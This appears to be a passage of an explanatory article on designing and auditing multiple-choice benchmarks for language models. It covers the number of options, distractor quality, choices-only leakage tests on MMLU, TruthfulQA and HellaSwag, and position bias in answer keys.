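Nonfunctional distractors are common. *Nonfunctional distractor analysis* found that 205 of the 649 distractors in 181 exam questions (31.6%) were nonfunctional, and only 38% of the questions had none. Such distractors make the correction for guessing too small, because a four-option question with one nonfunctional distractor effectively has three options.

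Benchmark makers can do the same analysis with a pool of models, but the best models make so few mistakes on an easy set that most distractors will look ineffective. Models from the same company may also share errors, so twenty models can provide much less evidence than twenty students.

### How many options should a question have?

Exam questions often have four or five options, but research on students favours three. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research found that cutting four or five options to three had little effect, on average, on how reliable scores were or how well questions separated stronger students from weaker ones. Scores rose by about four percentage points when four options became three. According to Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), Rodriguez recommended three options, one correct and two wrong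 but plausible, because "in most cases, only three are feasible". *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* reached a similar conclusion from three testing programmes, where questions seldom had more than three useful options.

Haladyna adds that writing a fourth or fifth option is usually a waste of the writer's time. Fewer options also make questions shorter, so students have time to answer more of them. That matters much less for models, which can answer thousands of questions.

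The case for more options is that they reduce lucky guesses. The size of this benefit follows from the formula that corrects for guessing. Dividing by (1 − chance) also divides the standard error by that amount, so a high chance level makes the corrected score less precise. The table gives the number of questions needed to match the precision of 1,000 four-option questions, assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among options that all work:

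| Options | Model knows 50% of answers | Model knows 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,135 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 932 |
| 10 | 733 | 820 |

If a model can answer half the questions without guessing, dropping from four options to three reduces precision as much as removing a sixth of the questions. If experts can write more than 20% more questions by leaving out the third distractor, they should probably leave it out. Going from four options to ten gives the same precision with about a quarter fewer questions, but each question needs six more distractors that are both plausible and wrong.

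MMLU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMLU, expanded the options from four to ten, with a language model writing the new distractors. Bayram (2026) notes in *Turkish MMLU Pro* that MMLU-Pro's makers also filtered the questions and had experts review the result. Ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 72% and 59%, so fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. The rest could come from better distractors, harder questions or new errors, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

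Bayram's own experiment shows the effect of extra options more clearly. He took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more to each question. A model picked the added options from other questions in the same subject, and it had to pick five even if none was suitable. On 981 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered in both versions, its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Astra got 115 questions wrong that it had got right with five options, and on 102 of those it chose an added option.

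The pattern of losses suggests that some borrowed options were correct answers rather than good distractors. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions with negative stems, compared with 5.9 points on the others. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the key is "trout", a borrowed "eagle" is also correct, as is almost anything else that isn't a mammal. Two reviewers checked 200 of the questions. One found 43 in which both the key and a borrowed option were defensible, and the other found 15 but left 25 unresolved.

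The reviewers weren't subject specialists, and Bayram couldn't establish whether they had used AI tools. The order of the options also changed between versions, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a lower score doesn't mean a test is better. Bayram advises against using the ten-option scores to rank models.

Benchmark writers should add an option only if it is tempting and clearly wrong, even if the number of options then varies between questions. A question with three good options is better than one with ten if two of the ten are correct.

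### Whose mistakes should the distractors reflect?

Nearly all advice on distractors is meant for tests taken by students. A language model may make different mistakes. For example, it might use the right method to average speeds but misread an unusual unit, a mistake few teachers would think of.

It is still reasonable to base wrong options on human misconceptions, because models learn largely from human writing, which contains plenty of them. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, was designed to measure how much models repeat human falsehoods. Human mistakes are also the right choice if the score is meant to support a claim about people, for example that a model won't mislead students about why a pressure cooker works.

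The case is weaker for measuring a model's own knowledge. Some researchers use models as stand-ins for students when evaluating distractors, but a 2025 survey that Zotos and colleagues cite found that such researchers rarely check the results against data from real students. There also seems to be little direct evidence on whether models choose the same distractors as students.

A benchmark maker could get around this by giving several weaker models the question without its options and using their most common wrong answers as distractors. But these distractors might be unfair to later models from the same companies, as can happen when benchmark makers filter questions against a model. Combining mistakes from a mixed pool of models with mistakes that experts have seen while teaching would reduce that risk.

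Models have also become fairly good at writing distractors. Zengaffinen and colleagues gave two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, 429 school mathematics questions and asked for three distractors each. When the models reasoned first, they reproduced about 52% of the human-written distractors. DeepSeek reproduced only 34% when it had to reply immediately. Its written reasoning usually followed the method that experts recommend: solve the problem, describe some likely errors, work each one through, then choose a set.

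Reasoning also reduced how often DeepSeek offered the correct answer as a distractor, from an average of 0.39 times per question to 0.02. Most of the remaining failures came from solving the problem wrongly or choosing poorly among the candidate distractors. Supplying the correct answer improved the match with human distractors by 8%. A benchmark team that uses a model to draft distractors should therefore give it the correct answer and have an expert make the final choice.

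School mathematics is a favourable case, though, because its common errors are well documented and it is easy to check whether an answer is wrong. Matching the human set is also only an indirect measure of quality, because an excellent distractor that the human writer didn't think of would count as a miss.

Some benchmark makers go further and automate the whole process. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects existing questions and answers that suit a user's field and has a model write all the distractors. On 11 topics in chemistry and healthcare, its rankings of ten models had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.89 with those from expert-written benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Model-written distractors can therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, at least in some fields. But even many bad questions may barely change a ranking if they lower every model's score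 by about the same amount, so this doesn't show that the individual questions are sound.

### BenchMarker's audit of 12 benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to check large numbers of individual questions. They had surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

For each of the 19 rules, a language model receives the rule's definition, three flawed examples and three sound ones, and decides whether a question breaks the rule. Balepur and colleagues tried 23 models as judges and compared their decisions with 3,419 new human labels on benchmark questions and 4,123 existing ones on university exam questions. For each rule, they chose the model that agreed best with the human labels.

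The judges checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and SuperGPQA. In seven of these, the judges found that over 90% of the questions had two or more errors, a level that educators consider unacceptable. Every question in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with model-generated options, broke at least two rules. Benchmarks taken from student exams had far fewer errors than the others. Among those others, SuperGPQA, which experts and models produced together, had the fewest. The most common problems were unclear wording, unfocused or incomplete stems, options that didn't fit grammatically, and implausible distractors.

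Balepur and colleagues then tested ten models on the same questions. Average accuracy was 75% on questions with two or more errors and 83% on the rest. Models scored lower on the questions with more errors in all 11 benchmarks where a comparison was possible, although the size of the gap varied. On MMLU the scores were 77% and 83%, and on SuperGPQA 45% and 57%.

Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing questions that appeared online, or whose options gave away the answer, left the ranking unchanged. To find out whether a smaller set of questions would reshuffle the models anyway, the team also drew random samples of the same size. These are the results for the top six models, with ranks in brackets:

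| Model | All questions | Random sample | Fewer than two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 87.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 86.8% (6) | 92.7% (5) |

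Statistical tests confirmed that the changes were larger than random sampling would produce. But scores were also higher on the random samples than on the full set, which shouldn't happen if both had the same mix of questions. This is probably because the samples matched the number of clean questions in each benchmark, so benchmarks with few clean questions counted for less. No model moved more than one place from its rank on the random samples. The changed mix of benchmarks therefore seems to account for about half the size of the largest shifts.

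### How far to trust the audit

The judges' agreement with people was modest. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human labels on 82% of the benchmark decisions, but a judge that never found a flaw would have matched 74%. Corrected for chance agreement, its score was 0.53 out of 1 on benchmark questions and 0.33 on university exam questions. Choosing the best judge for each rule should improve agreement, but the team chose the judges using the same labels it used to measure agreement, which tends to inflate the result.

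Small error rates add up over 19 rules. If the judges wrongly flagged a flawless question on each rule 5% of the time, independently, about a quarter of flawless questions would appear to have two or more errors. At a 10% rate, more than half would. The count also gives every rule the same weight, even though unsorted options, which are common in SuperGPQA, are a much smaller problem than an ambiguous stem.

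Graduate students in computer science supplied the new labels. They agreed with each other at least 85% of the time on every rule, and they could judge whether options were of equal length. But deciding whether a distractor in immunology is plausible, or whether a second option is also correct, takes an immunologist. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether questions followed the rule about a single best answer, had a similar problem. It answered only 56% of the questions correctly when the team tested it alongside the other models.

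The eight-point gap in accuracy doesn't prove that bad writing causes mistakes. Hard questions tend to have longer stems and more technical options, which judges may be more likely to flag as unclear. A model would do worse on flagged questions even if the writing were perfect. The team's analysis gives this explanation some support, since it found that questions with writing errors were harder but also better at separating strong models from weak ones. If the errors had only confused the models, the flagged questions should have separated them less well.

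Some flaws do have that effect on students. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* found that flaws in the stem and options made exam questions both harder and less discriminating, mainly because of negative stems and "none of the above". The difference might be between students and models, or it might come from the different mix of flaws. Testing models on the same questions before and after an expert repairs them would be a better way to find out.

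### Repairs that add new errors

BenchMarker can also help check whether a revised benchmark is better than the original. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with several right answers from 18% to 4%. But the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%, possibly because the filtering was automated.

The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing, so a model that picks it is marked wrong for a correct answer.

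These figures may be due more to the number of options than to the model that wrote them. A ten-option question has nine distractors instead of three, so there are three times as many chances for a flaw. If each distractor had the same risk as in MMLU, independently of the others, about 20% of ten-option questions would have an implausible distractor and 27% would have one that was also correct. The measured rates are slightly lower, so they don't necessarily mean that models write worse distractors than people. If the number of options is the bigger problem, a better writer would only partly solve it.

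Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to repair TruthfulQA questions. Each model saw the question and the errors that BenchMarker had found. Before the repair, 97% of the questions had two or more errors:

| Model | Two or more errors after repair | No errors after repair | At least one new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 68% | 26% | 62% |

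The repairs helped, but most questions remained flawed by BenchMarker's standard, and more than half gained a new error. Some of these new errors may be false alarms from the judges. Others are easy to explain because the rules can conflict. For instance, adding detail to a distractor to match the key's length may make the distractor vague or partly true. The team used a simple prompt, so several rounds of rewriting and checking might do better. Balepur and colleagues advise against using BenchMarker without human review. A subject expert needs to confirm that a rewritten question's key is still right and that none of its distractors has become right.

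## Can a model find the answer without reading the question?

The simplest way to check whether the options give away the key is a choices-only test, in which a model is given the options without the stem and has to pick one. The share it gets right is its choices-only accuracy, which should be close to chance if the options carry no information about the key. Testers also have to shuffle the options, because otherwise a model that always answers A will score above chance if the question writers put the key there too often.

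Language models often do much better than chance when they see only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options from three benchmarks, without the questions, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common letter. Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to a short description.

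The researchers also checked whether the models remembered which letter was correct. They restored the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could beat chance. In this and two similar checks, a model beat the baseline only once, and barely. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were apparently comparing the options with each other.

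### What the options can give away

Comparing the options can reveal the odd one out. A question in ARC asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because the other three belong in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), who report this example in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, then replaced the car engine with a gas stove. The model switched to the glass bottle, which is wrong.

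Length can be an even stronger cue. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers averaging 2.3 words with made-up ones averaging 11.2. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as length, negation and hedging. The classifier uses no subject knowledge and does not take the question as input. Given one correct and one made-up HaluEval answer, each picked at random, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval and so has the same flaw.

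An option can also stand out because it is more specific, as when the question writer qualifies only the key. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges, which asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor changes "minor" to "various". A lawyer could recognise the first phrase from the civil code without seeing the question. Simple rules hardly work on this exam. Choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%.

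Correct and wrong answers differ in style when different authors write them. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. One wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It flagged language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions. Each question has three wrong endings, so if they had errors at the same rate as the correct ones, about 56% of questions would have at least one wrong ending with an error. Bad grammar is therefore a modest cue. Absurdity is probably a bigger one, since Gemini flagged an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85.1% of the questions.

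### Training a small model on the options alone

A model may miss a pattern when it is only asked to guess, but learn the pattern from examples. Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to predict the correct answer from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

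| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA (two options) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column uses the formula from the first section. For MMLU it gives (0.39 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.19, and for MMLU-Pro (0.41 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.34. Going from four options to ten made lucky guesses rarer, but it didn't stop the model from finding the key from the options alone. After the correction for guessing, it did so nearly twice as often on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU.

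The extra distractors may have made the answer easier to find without the question, because a language model wrote them. If the trained model could spot all six added options and then choose among the original four as well as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% it got on MMLU-Pro. This comparison is rough because MMLU-Pro also has a different selection of questions. Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options. Choices-only accuracy there was 61%.

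They describe their accuracies as a lower bound on the share of questions that a model can solve without the stem, because a better classifier might find more. The corrected figures support that claim more safely, since a quarter of random guesses on MMLU are right, but they don't measure style alone. Qwen3-4B had learned a lot about the world before this training, so it may have picked some options because they were true.

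Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, or 14% after the correction. Benchmark makers who only prompt a model could miss more than half of the leak they would find by training one.

### How TruthfulQA's authors revised it

TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions were first meant for free-form answers, so many of the reference answers are paraphrases of each other, written to cover different wordings. The multiple-choice version reused these answers, putting one correct option among four or five wrong ones. Suppose the options are "You'll catch a cold", "You'll come down with a cold", "You'll get a cold" and "Nothing in particular". The first three mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so a model can pick the fourth without reading the question.

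The researcher Alex Turner pointed out this weakness, and the benchmark's authors responded in 2025 with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The new version has one correct answer and one wrong answer per question. The authors chose the wrong answers by hand to match the misconception and, where possible, kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length.

They also argued that the old scores were probably valid. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. They reasoned that if the extra wrong options had been helping models, capable models should have done better on the old version.

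The second part of that argument is weak, because chance level rose from about 20% to 50%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the new version. On the old version, if it used the odd-one-out trick to solve a quarter of the questions it didn't know and guessed the others among five options, it would score 76%. It would do better on the new version even though it was exploiting the old one. The correlation is better evidence, but it would also be high if all the models used the trick to a similar extent.

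The answers in the new version also contain cues to which is correct, as the 83% in the table indicates. Namjoo and colleagues found that their six-feature classifier labeled single answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The main cue is negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Without the feature that counts negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation is a cue because the truthful reply to a question based on a misconception is often "no".

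Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, recalculating after each removal, and put back any that did no harm. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs. Their classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, and the ranking of 14 open models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.915). But the procedure only removes patterns in the six features it measures. Someone would have to train a language model on the cleaned options, as Chandak and colleagues did, to find out what else remains.

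### HellaSwag and its replacement

Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models on HellaSwag with and without the description that the endings are supposed to complete. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the description was missing. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without it. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, so the models probably weren't simply remembering the answers.

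The result depends partly on the test method. In most of these runs, a program scored each ending separately by its probability under the model and took the highest, a method that rewards fluent text. When OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was instead given the four endings as a list and chose one, only 50% of its choices stayed the same without the description, compared with 74% under the probability method. Its accuracy on the list was about 86% with the description and 50% without, so the description clearly helped, though 50% is still twice chance level.

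An earlier version of the same project produced GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Models that received only the options scored lower on it than on HellaSwag, which suggested that the filtering had worked. But after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering seems to have removed the cues that an untrained model can use but left others that a model can learn through training. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker audit also estimated that slightly more of the questions in GoldenSwag had shortcuts (34%) than in HellaSwag (31%).

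### Does choices-only success require knowledge?

High choices-only accuracy doesn't always mean that the questions are bad, because a strong model might infer the question from the options and then answer it. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker paper gives an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only option connected with drinks. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can because it is recyclable. Both routes lead to the correct answer, but the second requires some of the knowledge that the question tests.

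Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models with and without the question stem, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models beat chance without the stem, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark without the stem, and in at least 25 with it. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

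Researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC and sorted the strategies into five types. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, described what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it picked the correct answer and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

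Part of that gap would appear even if guessing the question didn't lead the model to the right answer. A model usually writes a question that its chosen option would answer. If it picks the key because of a shallow cue and then makes up a question to fit, that question has a fair chance of matching the real one, while a question made up to fit a distractor will almost never match. Even when the model writes the question before its answer, it may have chosen the answer first.

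Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model chose, so the researchers ran several checks. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. When the researchers planted cues in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct option, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. So the reasoning isn't obviously misleading, but a model could pass these checks and still leave out a subtler cue. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence. They also couldn't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training.

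BenchMarker uses the same idea to separate shortcuts from inference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and guess the question, and the majority decides. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, this reduces the apparent shortcut rate from 83% to 6%. (The 83% is what strong models score when prompted. It happens to equal the score of Chandak and colleagues' small trained model.)

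The true rate for TruthfulQA is probably between those figures. The 83% is too high because it includes lucky guesses between two options. The 6% is probably too low because a full-sentence option can restate its question. For example, a model could choose "Nothing happens if you swallow an apple seed" because it opens with a negation, write down the question it obviously answers, and pass the check. GPT-5, the judge that compares the questions, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never found a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time.

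Ovcharov's legal exam better supports the view that models need knowledge to answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of 8,128 questions this way, even after he had removed those that a weaker model could answer without the question. Most of the 18 models he tested on this set scored about what they would get from their preference for certain letters. The four that did clearly better were all strong models, whereas a cue such as length should help weak models too. The strong models were probably recognising which options state the law correctly. They weren't simply picking the one option that quotes a statute, because searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the wording of the options scored only 12.8%.

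Recognising the only true statement among four takes real legal knowledge, but that isn't quite what the exam claims to test. A model can do it without deciding which rule applies to a case, which a judge has to do. If a benchmark claims to measure how well models apply rules to cases, inferring the answer from the options weakens that claim even when it takes expertise.

### Do models use shortcuts when they can see the question?

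A choices-only test puts a model in the unusual situation of seeing only the options. If it scores 50% without the stem and 80% with it, it might still have used the stem on every question where the stem was shown, so the scores don't establish that 50 of the 80 points came from the options.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with contrast pairs, which are two questions with the same options but different correct answers. For example, "the sun" is the correct answer to one question and "the rain" is the correct answer to the other. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one of the two right, whatever cue it follows. Guessing the question from the options doesn't help, because the options fit both questions.

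The researchers searched six sets of commonsense and science questions for existing pairs instead of writing new ones. They linked two questions if the key of each was close in meaning to a distractor of the other, then chose the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice. This produced 820 questions. Any model that relied on shortcuts much more than the others should have dropped in the ranking on this set, but the ranking of the 12 models hardly changed. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.91, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

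This is good evidence that shortcuts didn't determine the ranking of those models. It is weaker evidence about their scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on shortcuts about equally. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the strongest current ones, which are the best at guessing answers from the options alone.

If models used shortcuts when they could see the stem, questions with shortcuts should be easier for them. In BenchMarker's newer results, these questions were slightly harder in most of the 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy was 60% on the questions flagged for shortcuts and 78% on the rest. SuperGPQA was the clear exception, with 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. But BenchMarker only flags questions whose stem the models couldn't guess, and these may be unusual or badly worded,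 so they could be harder for other reasons.

SuperGPQA was also the exception in Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's study. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well with the stem hidden as with it visible, so their ordinary scores may depend a lot on the options. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned first. The researchers also read models' reasoning on ARC questions with the stem visible. The models still used shallow cues, but usually to check an answer after solving the problem.

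Training on a leaky benchmark is riskier. Namjoo and colleagues' project page describes 131 questions whose false answers have the features that usually mark a true one in TruthfulQA. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to follow the cue. When trained on the cleaned version instead, it got 45.0%.

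### Preventing the leak

The first precaution is to write the key and the distractors by the same process. If a model drafts the distractors, it should draft the key too, and an expert should then edit all the options to the same length and level of detail. *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends a consistent process because HellaSwag, which has human keys and machine distractors, had the highest choices-only accuracy of the paper's three benchmarks. But having one author write all the options isn't enough. A language model wrote every option in the imitation of MMLU, and choices-only accuracy was still 61%, perhaps because models, like people, write true statements differently from false ones.

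Contrast pairs avoid this problem, and authors can extend them to larger groups. For example, three questions with the options Chadwick, Thomson and Rutherford could ask who discovered the neutron, the electron and the atomic nucleus. Each name is the correct answer once, so a model that sees only the options and always picks the same name gets one of the three right. If the benchmark gives credit only when a model answers the whole group correctly, this strategy scores zero.

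Grouping questions this way widens the margin of error, because the questions in a group are closely related. Many subjects also lack options that are plausible for several questions. Question writers can instead put the substance in the stem. LEXam, a set of law exam questions, lists numbered statements in the stem and offers options such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found that models score at chance on LEXam when they see only the options, because the options contain no law.

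Authors should also run the choices-only test before release, using the strongest model available and, if there are enough questions, a model trained on the options. Leaks are harder to detect in small sets. With 1,000 four-option questions, the 95% margin around chance is about ±3 points, so a score of 30% is a clear warning. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the margin is about ±6 points. Using half of those for training widens the margin on the rest to nearly ±9 points, and even a fairly large leak could go unnoticed.

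Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, offer a cheap version of such an audit. They used three open models with fewer than ten billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They replaced every word of the stem with a mask and recorded the average accuracy:

| Benchmark | Stem visible | Stem masked |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
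| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each benchmark. Without the question, models score close to chance on CommonsenseQA, which was cut from five options to four, but keep most of their score on HellaSwag. Small untrained models can miss many clues in the answer options, so a low score is only weak evidence that the options don't give away the answer, while a high score is stronger evidence that they do. On MMLU, the score is 10% after correcting for guessing, about half of what Chandak and colleagues' trained model achieved.

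The "landscape" in the title describes how a model divides its probability among the options when it can see the stem. Song and Park record the probability of the model's first choice and how evenly the rest is spread:

residual entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of options, and the *p*ᵢ are the probabilities of the options the model didn't choose, rescaled to add up to 1. If a model gives its first choice 70% and the others 10% each, the result is 1. If the others get 28%, 1% and 1%, it is about 0.26, because only one of them has a substantial probability. The models' values for individual questions were almost uncorrelated, so Song and Park use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks, not to find weak distractors.

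One way to look for faulty individual questions is to replace the distractors with the names of cities. The key should then be obvious, so a question that models still get wrong may be faulty. People reviewed 30 such questions and found that models had missed 21 because of the method itself. In 15 of those, the question asked which option was not an example of something, so every city was also a correct answer. The other nine had possible faults, such as a wrong key. In a separate set of 373 MMLU questions, experts had already identified nine as flawed. The method flagged two of these and none of the sound questions. It can help reviewers decide which questions to check first, but it can't show that a benchmark is free of flaws.

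Deleting the questions that an audit flags as leaking their answers can still leave leaks that stronger models can use. Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each of 11,990 questions eight times from the options alone, in random orders, and removed those it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest, below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Rewriting the distractors can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov tried it, choices-only accuracy fell to 16.8%, which is also a leak because a test-taker could gain by avoiding the option that looks most likely.

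It is better to find out what led a model to the key, fix that fault, as with the car engine and the gas stove, and test the new version with a different model. Benchmark makers can publish the choices-only accuracy next to the ordinary score and measure it again when stronger models appear.

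## Does it matter where the correct answer is placed?

A model that can't answer a question still has to pick a letter, and many models pick some letters more often than others. This tendency, called position bias, can raise or lower a score if the correct answers are also spread unevenly across the letters.

### Two problems that combine

Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and picks B whenever it doesn't know. If a quarter of the correct answers are at B, it should get a quarter of the other questions right by luck and score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. If 40% of the correct answers are at B, it should score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76%. A model with the same knowledge that guesses at random should score 70% on both tests:

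| | 25% of correct answers at B | 40% of correct answers at B |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 70% | 70% |
| Picks B when unsure | 70% | 76% |

This model scores six points higher than an equally capable unbiased model because it favors B and B is overrepresented in the key. Its bias would give it no advantage on a balanced key, and an uneven key doesn't change an unbiased model's expected score. If only 10% of the correct answers were at B, the same bias would lower the model's score by six points.

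Real exams can have correct answers spread unevenly across the letters. In the Ukrainian judges' exam that Ovcharov studied, A is correct for 28.9% of the questions and D for 21.5%. When he showed Llama 3.1 8B the options without the questions, it picked A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. Its preference for A would by itself give a score of 28.7%, so the result is little evidence that the options give away the answers.

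Models that write questions also place the correct answers unevenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models used B and C most. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. Testing software can make the imbalance much worse. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that some open-source programs put every correct answer in GPQA Diamond at A by default.

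### A chi-square check

Benchmark makers can check a key by counting the correct answers at each letter and comparing the counts with an even split:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a 200-question benchmark has 44 correct answers at A, 66 at B, 52 at C and 38 at D. An even split would put 50 at each letter, so χ² = (36 + 256 + 4 + 144) / 50 = 8.8. With four letters, random placement gives a value above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so this answer key is suspiciously uneven.

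The result depends heavily on the number of questions. Ovcharov's 11,990 questions give a value of about 132, but a set of 200 with the same percentages would give 2.2 and pass easily. For a small set, an estimate of how much a model could gain is also useful. In the invented set, B is correct for 33% of the questions. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks B for the rest would score about three points higher than if it guessed the rest at random.

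The same check works for each subtask with at least 20 or so questions. If there are many subtasks, about one in twenty will fail even when the answers are placed randomly.

### A preference for a letter or for a place?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied position bias in 20 models. For six of them, they reported scores after moving every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original key, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

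Option A is normally also the first option, so these results don't show whether a model prefers the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In another test, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. To measure bias, they grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the original letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters.

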